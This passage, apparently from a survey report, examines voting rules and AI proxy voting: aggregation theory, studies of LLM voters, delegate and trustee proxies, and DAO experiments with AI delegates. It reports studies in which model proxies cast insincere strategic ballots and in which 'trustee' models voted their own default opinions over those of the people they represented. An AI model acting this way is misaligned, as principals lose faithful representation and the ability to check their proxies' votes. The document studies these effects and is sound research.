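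In interest votes, a cap per model penalizes people for choosing popular software. The thirty people with a shared model would have 1.67 votes between them and would lose to two people who each used a different model. The cap also might not reduce Ana's share of the vote. If all ten agents in the market ran on the same model, it would shrink every vote by the same factor, and she would still have 60 percent of the total.

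A cap per operator deals with Ana's copies more directly, but it has to be strict. If the same formula were applied to operators, the four principals would have weights of 1.22, 1.06, 1 and 1. Ana's share of the weight would fall to 28 percent, but she would keep 50 percent of the power because her slightly larger weight would win her every two-against-two split. Only a flat cap of one vote per operator would reduce her power to 25 percent.

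That flat cap gives each principal one vote as long as all operators run agents only for themselves. If a company ran proxies for a thousand customers, the cap would leave those customers with a single vote between them. Each customer still has a separate stake in the result, even though the company might be able to tamper with all thousand ballots. That risk is a good reason to let customers check how their proxies voted.

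## Which voting rule to use when language models are the voters

After a community decides who votes and how much each vote counts, it still needs a rule for combining the votes. Designers of multi-agent systems have often given little thought to this rule. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 systems and found that most either let one agent decide or used plurality voting.

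### Nine ballots, three winners

Suppose the computing market has grown to nine principals with one vote each, who rank the options like this:

- Four principals: auction, queue, cap
- Three principals: cap, queue, auction
- Two principals: queue, cap, auction

| Rule | How it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each ballot counts for its first choice | The auction wins with 4 votes to the cap's 3 and the queue's 2 |
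| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first choices drops out and its ballots move to their next choice, until one option is left | The queue drops out, then the cap beats the auction by 5 to 4 |
| Borda | With three options, 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second | The queue wins with 11 points to 8 for each rival |
| Pairwise majority | Compares the options two at a time | The queue wins, beating the auction by 5 to 4 and the cap by 6 to 3 |

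A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in pairwise votes. There may be none, because majority preferences can form a cycle, and even when there is one, the Borda count can choose a different option. If five principals ranked the options auction, queue, cap and the other four ranked them queue, cap, auction, a majority would prefer the auction to either rival. The queue would still win the Borda count by 13 points to 10, because nobody ranks it last.

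Approval and cumulative voting use information that a ranking doesn't contain. In approval voting, the result depends on where each voter draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable options. If all nine principals approve their top two, the queue wins. If they approve only their favorites, the auction wins. If the queue's two supporters also approve the cap and everyone else approves only their favorite, the cap wins. In cumulative voting, each voter divides a fixed number of points among the options and can show a strong preference by putting all the points on one.

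Under a consensus procedure, agents discuss until a majority, a larger share or all of them agree on one option, depending on the threshold. None of the three options starts as the first choice of more than half of the nine principals, so they would have to keep talking while the status quo stayed in place.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking and also meet three conditions. First, if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B. Second, the collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two. Third, no single voter's preferences always prevail. Plurality voting violates the second condition. The auction finishes ahead of the cap in the nine ballots, but if someone withdraws the queue, the cap beats the auction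 by 5 to 4. An agent that can predict the ballots could therefore change the winner by adding or withdrawing a proposal, even one that isn't a clone of another.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Voters can also gain by misreporting what they want. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this can happen under any rule that always picks one winner without using chance, unless one voter is a dictator. The proof assumes that voters may have any ranking and that at least three options can win. In the plurality vote above, a supporter of the queue who likes the auction least can gain by voting for the cap. This creates a tie at four votes each, and if ties go to the cap, the cap wins instead of the auction. The theorem guarantees that such opportunities exist, but not that they are common or that voters will recognize them.

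Working out a strategic ballot can be too much trouble for human voters, but software can try every possible ballot. With five options there are only 120 complete rankings, or 32 sets of options to approve. A proxy that is loyal to its principal may have a reason to cast the strategic ballot, and then the ballots no longer reliably show what the principals want. Keeping ballots secret until the count makes strategic voting harder, though an agent may still be able to predict how others on its own base model will vote.

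Both theorems assume that voters may rank the options in any order, but votes on a number often avoid the problem. If each principal has an ideal cap and likes other caps less the further they are from it in either direction, the community can adopt the median proposal. With ideal caps of 20, 25, 30, 40 and 60 percent, the result is 30 percent, and the principal who wants 60 can't raise it by asking for 100.

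### Tests of strategic voting

There is little direct evidence on how well language models find strategic ballots. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026) presents a test made up of 600 small elections. In each one, the model gets a ranking to treat as its own, the other four voters' ballots, and the voting rule with its tie-break. In half of the elections, the model could get a result it ranks higher by voting insincerely. A program tries every ballot the model could cast to determine whether the model missed such an opportunity, used one, or voted insincerely when that could not help.

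So far the paper has scores only for simple baselines. In the elections with an opportunity for manipulation, a random ballot improved the result 22 percent of the time. The rate varied by voting rule, from 13 percent under the Borda count to 30 percent under instant runoff. Borda may still be vulnerable to skilled manipulators. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate, and instant runoff was comparatively hard.

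Strategic voting can also backfire. If the auction's four supporters tried to hurt the queue in the Borda count by ranking it last, the cap would win with 12 points, which is the result they like least. Agents running on the same model may be especially prone to this, because they are likely to try the same tactic at once.

*PoliticalSim* (2026), a simulation of elections and lawmaking, tests how model voters respond to polls. In its standard setup, agents see the first-round vote counts, a reminder of their own earlier vote, and a statement that they may vote strategically to avoid wasting their vote. Where applicable, they also see the names of the likely winners. Without a poll, agents using a small Llama model spread their votes more widely, and about four candidates had meaningful support. Agents using a small Gemma model spread their votes most when the researchers shuffled the counts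 among the candidates. Both models thus responded to the support they saw. This response could be strategic, but *PoliticalSim* interprets the Llama result as a tendency to align with other voters.

### How models fill in their ballots

Models' votes can also change for reasons unrelated to the options. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 each simulate 180 voters choosing among 24 city projects in Zurich, then compared the results with those of 180 students who had faced the same choice. They compared collective rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

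Across four kinds of ballot, the students' collective rankings had an average τ of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the list, LLaMA-2's new ranking had a τ of −0.2 with its old one. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but reversing only the project numbers moved some of its lowest-ranked projects up. Neither model simply favored projects near the top of the list. The individual agents gave convincing reasons for their votes, so the researchers noticed these inconsistencies only when they compared the totals.

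These models are long out of date, and newer ones may vote more consistently. Still, a community can easily guard against order bias by giving each voter the options in a different order and with different labels. Otherwise, all agents running on the same model will share any such bias.

Yang and colleagues suggested that cumulative voting might suit model voters better than ranking, because GPT-4's cumulative ballots agreed best with its other ballots. But LLaMA-2 often assigned more than the ten points it had. Later experiments with Llama 3, described below, found no consistent advantage for cumulative voting.

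A different problem with approval voting is that it can end in ties. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that it failed to produce a decision in 59 percent of cases when Llama 3 agents used it in discussions. The agents were so agreeable that they often approved every answer. In a vote on rules where any proposal with enough approvals passes, agents like these could pass nearly everything. GPT-4 was more selective in the Zurich study, where it approved a median of five of the 24 projects, while students approved anywhere from two to all 24.

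Agents may also prefer their own proposals. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, the master's thesis behind the same experiments, Kaesberg (2024) let agents vote for their own answers. Hiding who had proposed each answer had no consistent effect on accuracy. Agents could still have favored their own answers, since a model may recognize its answer without a name on it. Simulated legislatures, covered later, give more direct evidence about self-votes.

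### Voting compared with consensus

Kaesberg and colleagues wanted to change only the decision procedure. Three agents with different expert personas, all running on the same Llama 3 model, discussed each question. In the voting versions, they talked for three rounds and then used simple, ranked, approval or cumulative voting. In the consensus versions, each agent said whether it agreed with the previous answer, and discussion ended once more than half, more than 66 percent or all of them agreed, depending on the version.

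The headline result is that voting did 13.2 percentage points better on reasoning tasks and consensus 2.8 points better on knowledge tasks. The first figure is the average of three very different gaps: 13.1 points on reading comprehension, 0.2 on questions that need several steps and 26.4 on murder mysteries. The last gap arose because the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, had trouble following the instructions for murder mysteries under consensus. It disappeared with the 70-billion-parameter model. Kaesberg gives the full results for both models and adds a set of hard mathematics problems:

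| Test | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B | One 70B agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| Several-step questions (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
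| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |
| Hard mathematics | 8.4 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 | 26.7 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for reading comprehension, where they measure overlap with the right answer. The voting averages leave out approval voting, and the single agent reasoned step by step.

Only the reading test showed a large difference between voting and consensus that was similar for both models. Some of the reading questions have no answer in the text. With the 8B model, consensus did better on these questions and voting did better on the rest. The other tests provide only weak evidence for a general rule of voting on reasoning tasks and seeking consensus on knowledge tasks. With the larger model, voting did slightly better than consensus on general knowledge and much worse on mathematics. The single agent beat both group averages on five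 of the seven tests.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of how the agents counted votes, because voting took 3.38 rounds on average and consensus only 1.42. The extra rounds gave the voting groups more time to drift off the subject. When the researchers varied the number of discussion rounds before a simple vote, accuracy tended to fall as the number rose.

### Ranked ballots and richer ones

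Zhao and colleagues compared the rules more directly by having ten agents on the same model independently rank the possible answers to each question, then applying different rules to the same ballots. With GPT-4 on MMLU, following one randomly chosen agent's ballot gave 75.6 percent accuracy. Plurality gave 82.5 percent, and the five other ranked rules, including Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs, all gave 81.9 percent. Three voters were enough to produce most of the gain. When they replaced some agents with random voters, most rules stayed accurate until four of the ten voted randomly.

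In one exception, a small Llama model scored 24.5 percent with Borda and 22.2 percent with plurality on the ten-option MMLU-Pro test. Borda and ranked pairs were also better at keeping wrong answers out of the top places, which matters when a vote produces a shortlist instead of a winner.

Later studies of other tasks have also found small differences between voting rules. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina and colleagues (2026) combined several models' rankings of the values expressed in interviews, and majority voting and Borda brought nearly identical gains. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), which ranked business ventures, Borda, Copeland and two other methods gave similar results. This is probably because similar models often share a clear favorite, which almost any sensible rule picks. The nine principals disagree much more, so their result depends heavily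 on the rule.

Collecting more information from each voter seems to help more than counting rankings differently. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) tested methods that use more than the vote counts, and one of them beat plain majority voting for every combination of models. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) found that combining the models' probabilities for each answer had the highest average accuracy among methods that ask each model only once, at 80.3 percent with a group of smaller models and 86.7 percent with larger ones. At least one model had the right answer 92.9 percent of the time in the first group and 95.4 percent in the second, so even this method missed many questions that at least one model had answered correctly.

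### Whether to debate before voting

Agents that discuss a question before voting can correct each other's mistakes, but they can also spread them. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared several forms of debate among five agents with a majority vote on their first answers. On seven tests with a small Qwen model, plain voting averaged 76.9 percent and the best form of debate 73.8 percent. With a small Llama model, the figures were 72.4 and 69.9 percent.

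Voting's overall lead in the Qwen results comes entirely from the simple arithmetic test, where voting got 99 percent of the problems right and the best form of debate got 76 percent. On the other six tests combined, that form of debate was very slightly ahead. With Llama, voting led more broadly, on six of the seven tests.

Choi and colleagues explain why debate may not help with a model in which agents treat each other's answers as evidence. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong answers a combined weight of 2, so it has a 60 percent chance of answering correctly. It then sees five answers from agents like itself and adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. On average three of the five are right, so the new chance is

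(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 60 percent

The agents' average chance of being right stays the same from one round of debate to the next, a property mathematicians call a martingale. In any single debate, though, a lucky or unlucky start can pull all the agents toward the same answer. They then agree more, but their agreement is no better evidence that the answer is right.

The model leaves out the main reason to debate, which is that a good argument may be more persuasive than a bad one. Choi and colleagues improved debate by giving correct answers more influence, but outside a test nobody knows in advance which answers are correct. A community can at least have agents write down their views before they see anyone else's. In one experiment by Kaesberg and colleagues, each agent drafted an answer alone and then saw only the others' answers from the previous round. This raised accuracy on StrategyQA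 by 7.4 points.

Discussion also makes agents less willing to object. According to Kaesberg, about 70 percent of agents on StrategyQA challenged the group's answer when they saw only the answer, but the rate fell by about 60 points when they also saw the discussion. Revising the answer after an objection made it worse more often than better, but a community that relies on dissent to reveal problems should still record objections before discussion starts. AgentCity's procedure already begins with a straw poll, which could serve as that record.

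### Pooling probabilities and knowing when to abstain

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, propose a method called Conformal Social Choice, which lets a group of agents refer a question to a human instead of always acting on the most popular answer. It works as follows:

1. Each agent *i* gives every option *y* a probability πᵢ(y), and the system averages them: P(y) = (1/N) Σ πᵢ(y), where *N* is the number of agents. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool.
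2. The system does the same for *n* practice questions with known answers and records 1 − P(right answer) for each. A high value means that the group gave the right answer little support.
3. For a tolerated error rate α, it sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this value *q*.
4. On a new question, it keeps every option whose average probability is at least 1 − q. If one option is left, the system acts on it. If several are left, a human chooses among them, and if none is left, a human reviews the whole question.

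With 99 practice questions and α = 0.05, *q* is the 95th value. If *q* is 0.74, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.26. If three options have average probabilities of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, the system keeps the first two, so a human decides.

The method guarantees that the right answer is among the kept options at least 95 percent of the time on average. This holds even if the agents are overconfident, as long as the new questions come from the same mix as the practice questions. The method doesn't guarantee that when only one option is left, that option is right 95 percent of the time. The number of debate rounds must be fixed in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover a system that stops as soon as one option remains.

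Wang and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on 4,158 multiple-choice questions. The three agents disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and after three more rounds they unanimously chose a wrong answer on 23.9 percent of these. Counting the questions they agreed on from the start, they were unanimously wrong on 586. The method kept more than one option for 81.9 percent of those 586 questions, so they would have gone to a human. So would 31.9 percent of the questions the agents unanimously got right.

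The method's results varied widely by subject. In law, it flagged 97.5 percent of the wrong unanimous answers but also 95.9 percent of the right ones, so it left nearly all the decisions to humans. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4 percent of the wrong ones. A much simpler rule, which acts only if the leading option's average probability is at least 0.95, caught 79.4 percent of the wrong unanimous answers overall and held back 26.8 percent of the right ones. Most of the benefit therefore comes from being able to abstain. The more elaborate method adds the guarantee and a shortlist for the human.

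How a system pools probabilities also affects how much influence one agent has. *RE-PRESENT* adds the logarithms of the probabilities, while Wang and colleagues average the probabilities themselves. If two agents give an option 0.6 and a third gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.40, but the geometric mean, which corresponds to averaging logarithms, is only 0.15 before rescaling. Adding logarithms therefore lets a single agent almost veto an option. That may help when each agent knows something the others don't, but it is dangerous when one of them might be hostile.

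### Choosing rules when there is no right answer

The accuracy comparisons all used questions with right answers, so they are relevant to forecasting what a rule will do, but they can't show which aggregation rule treats Chen and Dana fairly. Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem apply directly because they concern preferences. The findings on ballot order also apply directly, because the Zurich voters were choosing projects they liked.

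For a vote on interests with several options, pairwise comparison has the clearest justification. If the queue wins, no majority would have preferred the auction or the cap to it. The community should fix the tie-break and the method for resolving cycles before anyone makes a proposal, and collect all ballots before anyone sees a count. It also needs a separate threshold for replacing the status quo, since the most popular of three changes may still be worse than no change.

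Conformal Social Choice could help with forecasts if a market had records of the effects of earlier rules. Agents might predict whether waits will get shorter, stay the same or get longer, and the result could be measured later. The method would need at least 19 past cases to guarantee that the options it keeps include the correct one at least 95 percent of the time, without always keeping all three. A new market won't have that many cases, and a novel rule may differ so much from earlier ones that the guarantee no longer applies.

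A preference has no correct answer to check it against. If an agent gives the cap 60 percent, it may be estimating the chance that the cap will work or the chance that Chen wants it. The average of these numbers has no clear meaning unless the ballot specifies which one to estimate.

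## Agents that vote on behalf of people

An agent that fills in Chen's ballot has Chen to check its answer against. If Chen has given an instruction, the agent should follow it. But people use proxies to avoid reading every proposal, so the agent often has to work out a vote from what it knows about them. People disagree about what exactly it should be trying to work out.

### Three standards for a faithful proxy

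A proxy could cast the vote its principal would cast today, the vote the principal would choose after learning the facts and thinking them over, or the vote that serves the principal's interests, even if the principal would never agree to it.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects these standards to an old debate about politicians. Delegates vote as their constituents would, while trustees vote on their own judgment. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that a representative who gives up his judgment to their opinion betrays them. The standard of considered views resembles "extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that AI should follow the values people would have if they were better informed, more rational and had more time to think.

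In the computing market, these standards could lead to three different votes for Dana. A proxy that predicts her vote picks the first-come queue, which seems fair to her. She hasn't noticed that Ana's six agents would nearly always reach the front of it. If she had, she would prefer the cap, so a proxy that predicts her considered view picks that. A proxy that looks after her interests picks the auction, because her jobs can run in the afternoon, when hours would be cheap. It does so even though she objects to selling hours to the highest bidder and would still object after reflection.

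Fulay and colleagues measured how far a delegate and a trustee can diverge. GPT-4o wrote biographies of a hundred imaginary Americans, and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic then voted for them on policy proposals. As a delegate, the model predicted each person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes and a no would be for that person, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version it did so for each of six five-year periods, and the scores for each option were added up as

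U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The trustee votes yes if yes has the higher total.

The choice of α can decide the vote. Suppose a model scores a new rail tax at 30, 50, 60, 60, 60 and 60 for some voter, and having no tax at 50 throughout. With α = 1, the tax wins 320 to 300. With α = 0.5, it loses 83 to 98. Whoever sets α therefore has some control over every ballot the trustee casts.

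On a proposal to increase immigration to the United States, average support was 59 percent when the models acted as delegates and 92 percent when they acted as trustees with a long view. The models favored more immigration when they voted without any biography, too. Across the contested proposals, GPT-4o's votes matched its default position for 63 percent of voters when it acted as a delegate and 83 percent when it acted as a trustee. For the other three models, the match rate was 11 to 15 points higher when they acted as trustees.

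Trustees also moved toward expert opinion on topics where experts largely agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. But the models' default opinions matched the experts' on all of these topics, so the trustees may have been following their own opinions again. The voters were imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether they would have changed their minds after some thought.

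The delegate standard is much easier to check, since a community can ask people how they would have voted. A trustee needs a theory of what is good for the person it represents, and in practice the model supplies that theory. The delegate standard is therefore the safer default for votes on interests, though a proxy could still warn Dana about Ana's agents before it votes for the queue.

### Judging a proxy by the outcome

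As noted earlier, Jarrett and colleagues judge a proxy by whether using it changes the expected payoffs from the group's decision. Comparing only what the proxy and the person say could miss how small discrepancies compound over several rounds of discussion. Their measure is

max L( E[Q(ω)] with the person, E[Q(ω)] with the proxy )

Here ω is the outcome, Q gives each participant's payoff from it, and L measures the difference between the two sets of payoffs. The maximum covers every decision procedure and payoff function under consideration. A result of zero means that replacing the person does not change expected payoffs under any of them.

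The maximum over procedures matters because a wrong vote can change the outcome under one procedure but not another. If a proposal wins by 100 votes to 1, a proxy that votes against its owner's wishes doesn't change the result, so it would pass a test based on that vote alone. It would fail a test that also covered a procedure that draws one ballot at random, because its ballot could be the one drawn.

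Jarrett and colleagues tried the idea on data from 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of three to five wrote opinions on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafted a consensus statement, each person wrote a critique, and the mediator revised the draft. The researchers trained two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques in people's place, and tested them on people and questions that were not in the training data.

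Untrained proxies significantly lowered the estimated payoffs. Trained proxies lowered them little or not at all, whether they replaced one participant or the whole group. In a second test, a large model judged the revised statements against the originals. The quality of a proxy made little difference when it replaced only one person, probably because the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques. The small untrained model scored 13 percent below the ceiling when it replaced one person and 30 percent below when proxies replaced everyone.

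These results are encouraging, but the task was narrow. The participants had already written their own opinions, so the proxies only had to react to a draft, and another model, rather than the participants, estimated the payoffs. Jarrett and colleagues say they built the proxies to simulate decisions and don't advocate using them to replace human accountability.

### Errors that cancel and errors that lean

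Outcome tests on whole groups can miss proxies' mistakes because opposite mistakes cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a proposal, 520 of them want it, and their proxies are right 85 percent of the time. If the 150 mistakes split evenly between supporters and opponents, the proposal still gets 520 votes, even though 150 people's votes were reversed. If the mistakes affect 110 supporters and 40 opponents instead, the proposal gets 450 votes and fails.

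When models predict real people's votes, their errors do skew toward one side. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model to predict the votes of survey respondents in three American presidential elections, with 5,141 respondents for 2020 alone. The models were given each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. They predicted individual votes correctly nearly 85 percent of the time, but for some demographic groups the predicted vote share was wrong by 10 points or more.

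One reason is that the best guess for each person can be a bad guess for the group. If 60 of 100 people with the same profile vote Democratic, a model built to be right as often as possible should predict a Democratic vote for all 100. It will be right 60 percent of the time and overstate the Democratic share by 40 points. Repeated queries return the same guess. Adding up the model's probabilities would give the right total if those probabilities were accurate, but then no proxy would be casting its own principal's vote.

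Qi and colleagues found that leaving some personal details out of the profile could reduce errors. When they left out education, Claude's largest error for any education group fell by 64 percent. Leaving out gender reduced the largest error for any gender group by 42 percent for Claude and 22 percent for Llama. But leaving out race raised the average error across racial groups by more than 40 percent, so hiding personal details doesn't always help. Telling a model to be fair could double the error for a group.

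Other studies have found different biases. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), predictions were more accurate for people who described themselves as younger, liberal and college-educated. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested voting advice using German survey data. The language model recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of respondents, while an expert-designed model recommended it to 20 percent, and 15 percent said they had voted for it. Some people may not vote for the party that best fits their policy views, so the comparison with the expert-designed model is better evidence of bias than the comparison with reported votes. A German community therefore can't rely on an American study that finds a liberal lean to decide which way to correct its proxies.

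Qi and colleagues, however, cite earlier work, by a group that included Majumdar, in which AI choices matched human choices more consistently for the group than for individuals. They suggest that aggregating choices cancels out random mistakes but not systematic ones. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes AI proxies for company shareholders, cites studies in which models predicted votes well from a person's earlier votes and showed less bias when they had more personal context. A proxy with years of information about Dana should therefore do better than one with only her age and education.

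That assumes Dana tells her proxy the truth. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) is a theoretical study of how people choose what to reveal to their proxies. If Dana learned that proxies tend to favor auctions, for instance, she might exaggerate her dislike of them to compensate.

### One person, one bot

The most ambitious use of proxies would be to run a country. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) describes a system in which every citizen has an AI agent that reads each bill and votes on it according to the citizen's opinions, ethical intuitions and views on spending. Citizens decide how much freedom to give their agents and can step in on any question. This would allow direct democracy without requiring everyone to study every law.

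Lavi compares the agents to lawyers, who bring expertise to a client's case, and says they should not be political clones. The comparison does not settle which of the three standards applies. An agent that mirrors a person's opinions could vote differently on a bill from one that uses its expertise, as in Dana's case.

The proposal assumes that developers will fix hallucinations, bias and errors. Lavi discusses several objections that would remain:

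- **Populism.** Citizens may hold irresponsible opinions when they don't have to carry out the results. Lavi's answer is to keep constitutional principles that are harder to change than ordinary laws.
- **Manipulation.** Agents would get much of their information from digital media, so a false story could sway many of them quickly. Citizens might choose which sources their own agents use.
- **Privacy.** Lavi argues that armies and banks manage to protect their secrets, that people care less about political privacy than they did, and that they may need it less once power is widely distributed.
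- **Power.** Someone powerful would have to build the system and then give up control of it. Lavi calls this the most pressing worry and has no real solution, arguing only that the system has some chance of adoption if someone develops it and none otherwise.

The reply on privacy is the least convincing. A secret ballot also protects people from employers, relatives and vote buyers, and those pressures exist in democracies too. An agent that can predict its owner's vote on any bill holds a record far more revealing than a ballot paper. The argument about power also leaves out the company that supplies the models, which could shift millions of votes by changing a single model.

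### Proxies in blockchain organizations

AI proxies have mainly been tried in DAOs, the token-voting organizations mentioned earlier, whose records are public. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) reports that turnout in DAOs is often well below 10 percent of eligible members. With so few people voting, a handful of large token holders can decide the result.

Event Horizon, a company that runs voting pools, tried to change this in Arbitrum, a DAO that governs a blockchain network. In September 2024 the DAO lent it the voting power of 7 million ARB tokens for one year, so that small holders could vote with more weight. It had hoped for more than 2,600 voters, but Event Horizon's *The mission* reports that only about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal in the first six months. The company then let users create an agent by answering a few questions in under two minutes, and within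 two weeks it had more than 150 agents.

Event Horizon asked whether people would prefer 10 humans voting by hand or 10,000 agents that match their owners' preferences with 90 percent accuracy. The 90 percent figure was hypothetical, and even at that accuracy, the errors could favor one side. The company also admitted that it couldn't be certain each agent belonged to a different person. It had recently responded to an incident involving false identities by monitoring IP addresses and shutting down suspicious clusters.

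The pool's voting rules made such errors more serious. According to Event Horizon's documentation, the agents vote on a duplicate of each proposal, and the winning side gets the pool's entire vote. If a bare majority is enough, 76 of 150 agents could direct all 7 million tokens. Event Horizon offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and its pool was likely to decide it. That would have prevented the worst outcomes, but it would also have left its users without a vote when their votes mattered most.

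Capponi and colleagues took a different approach. They built an agent on GPT-4o mini and had it vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. It could read the proposal, the forum discussion, similar earlier proposals and the progress of the vote. They compared its choices with the results in several ways:

| Measure | All proposals | Contested proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice matched the final result | 92.5% | 54.2% |
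| Average share of voting power that agreed with the agent | 91% | 45% |
| Average share of individual voters who agreed with the agent | 91% | 67% |

Only 156 proposals were contested, meaning that the winning option had at most 60 percent of the voting power. Across all proposals, the winning option had 94 percent on average, so most of the votes were easy to predict. The agent did almost as well, at 91.7 percent, when it couldn't see the discussion or the vote count.

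Capponi and colleagues report that human voters who took part in at least five votes agreed with the final result 76.6 percent of the time on average, and conclude that the agent could stand in for an average voter. But the gap between the agent and human voters nearly disappears when the measure is weighted by voting power, with the agent scoring 91.2 percent and humans 90.8 percent. Capponi and colleagues don't compare the agent with a simple rule such as always supporting the proposal, which might do well where most proposals pass easily.

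Matching the majority also doesn't show that an agent represents someone, because a proxy for a member who usually loses should usually disagree with the result. The agent had no particular principal. It was instructed to choose whatever would maximize the organization's long-term growth, which makes it a trustee for the DAO as a whole. There is little sign that it was a good trustee, since token prices rose after roughly half of the decisions it endorsed, much as they did after the decisions the DAOs actually made.

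### Where these efforts stand

*Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, a commentary on DAOs, reports that several projects closed between September 2025 and March 2026. It says that Event Horizon's agents handled over $204 million in votes, and that the effort effectively ended when Arbitrum let the one-year loan of voting power expire.

The original records differ from this account. Event Horizon (2024) reported the $204 million in October 2024 as a running total across several DAOs, and in December it was still only exploring AI voting agents. In May 2025, L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* gave members a choice between keeping the loan, cutting it to 100,000 tokens and ending it. L2BEAT, itself a voting delegate in the DAO, pointed out that members had approved a plan to involve more people, not a switch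 to AI agents. Event Horizon supported the proposal. Members chose the cut, so 6.9 million tokens went back to the treasury through a vote rather than because the loan expired.

Event Horizon's Arbitrum pool continued after the cut but had almost no voters left by March 2026. In October 2025, Goverland, a site that tracks DAO votes, showed 229 votes for a proposal in the pool, 123 against and 32 abstentions. It showed only two votes on a proposal in March 2026.

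The other closures in the commentary are weak evidence about AI proxies. x23.ai summarized proposals and tracked delegates, while Tally and Polkassembly ran general voting websites. The commentary attributes the closures mainly to a lack of steady income.

NEAR, another blockchain network, planned to introduce AI delegates in stages. Under NEAR Foundation's *AI Governance Product Roadmap*, a dashboard that evaluates proposals was due in late 2025, an agent that votes based on those evaluations in early 2026, and an agent that manages group membership in the following quarter. The voting agent was to apply the same criteria for everyone at first, with personal versions later. The team released an early version of the dashboard. But House of Stake, NEAR's governance body, doesn't mention AI delegates in its plan for April to December 2026.

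That plan also paused a scheme for officially endorsed human delegates. Of the 425 addresses that had locked up tokens to vote, only 139 had delegated their votes, and 56 had chosen an endorsed delegate. People who lock up tokens mostly seem to want to vote themselves. AI delegates may appeal more to the much larger group who don't take part, but they would still have to set one up.

In February 2026, Ethereum cofounder Vitalik Buterin proposed that DAO members use their own AI models, trained on their past messages and stated values, to vote privately on the thousands of decisions DAOs face. According to a news story republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the aim is to stop people from handing their votes to large token holders. BeTrueCore, a project working on private voting, replied that low turnout and concentrated power are real problems, but argued that people should cast their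 own votes, with cryptography to protect them from pressure.

EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) reports that ERC-8436, a draft standard for group decisions by AI agents, entered Ethereum's repository in October 2026. Such a standard could make it easier for agents from different makers to vote together, but it would not necessarily ensure that each agent votes as its owner would want.

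## Votes passed from agent to agent

A proxy may know how much Chen minds waiting but little about scheduling software. Under liquid delegation, it can vote or pass Chen's vote to another agent, which may pass it on again. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) cites the German Pirate Party as the most impressive example of this kind of voting. The party adopted the LiquidFeedback platform for it in 2010.

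### Following a vote along the chain

A delegation graph has a node for each voter. When a voter delegates, an arrow points from that voter to the delegate. If voters can't split their votes, each has at most one outgoing arrow. A ballot's weight is the number of voters whose delegation chains end at the agent that casts it, including that agent.

Suppose the computing market gives each principal one vote. Chen's agent passes its vote to Dana's, which passes both votes to Ben's. Ben's agent then casts three votes and Ana's casts one. If Ben's agent fails to vote, all three votes go uncast and Ana's agent decides alone.

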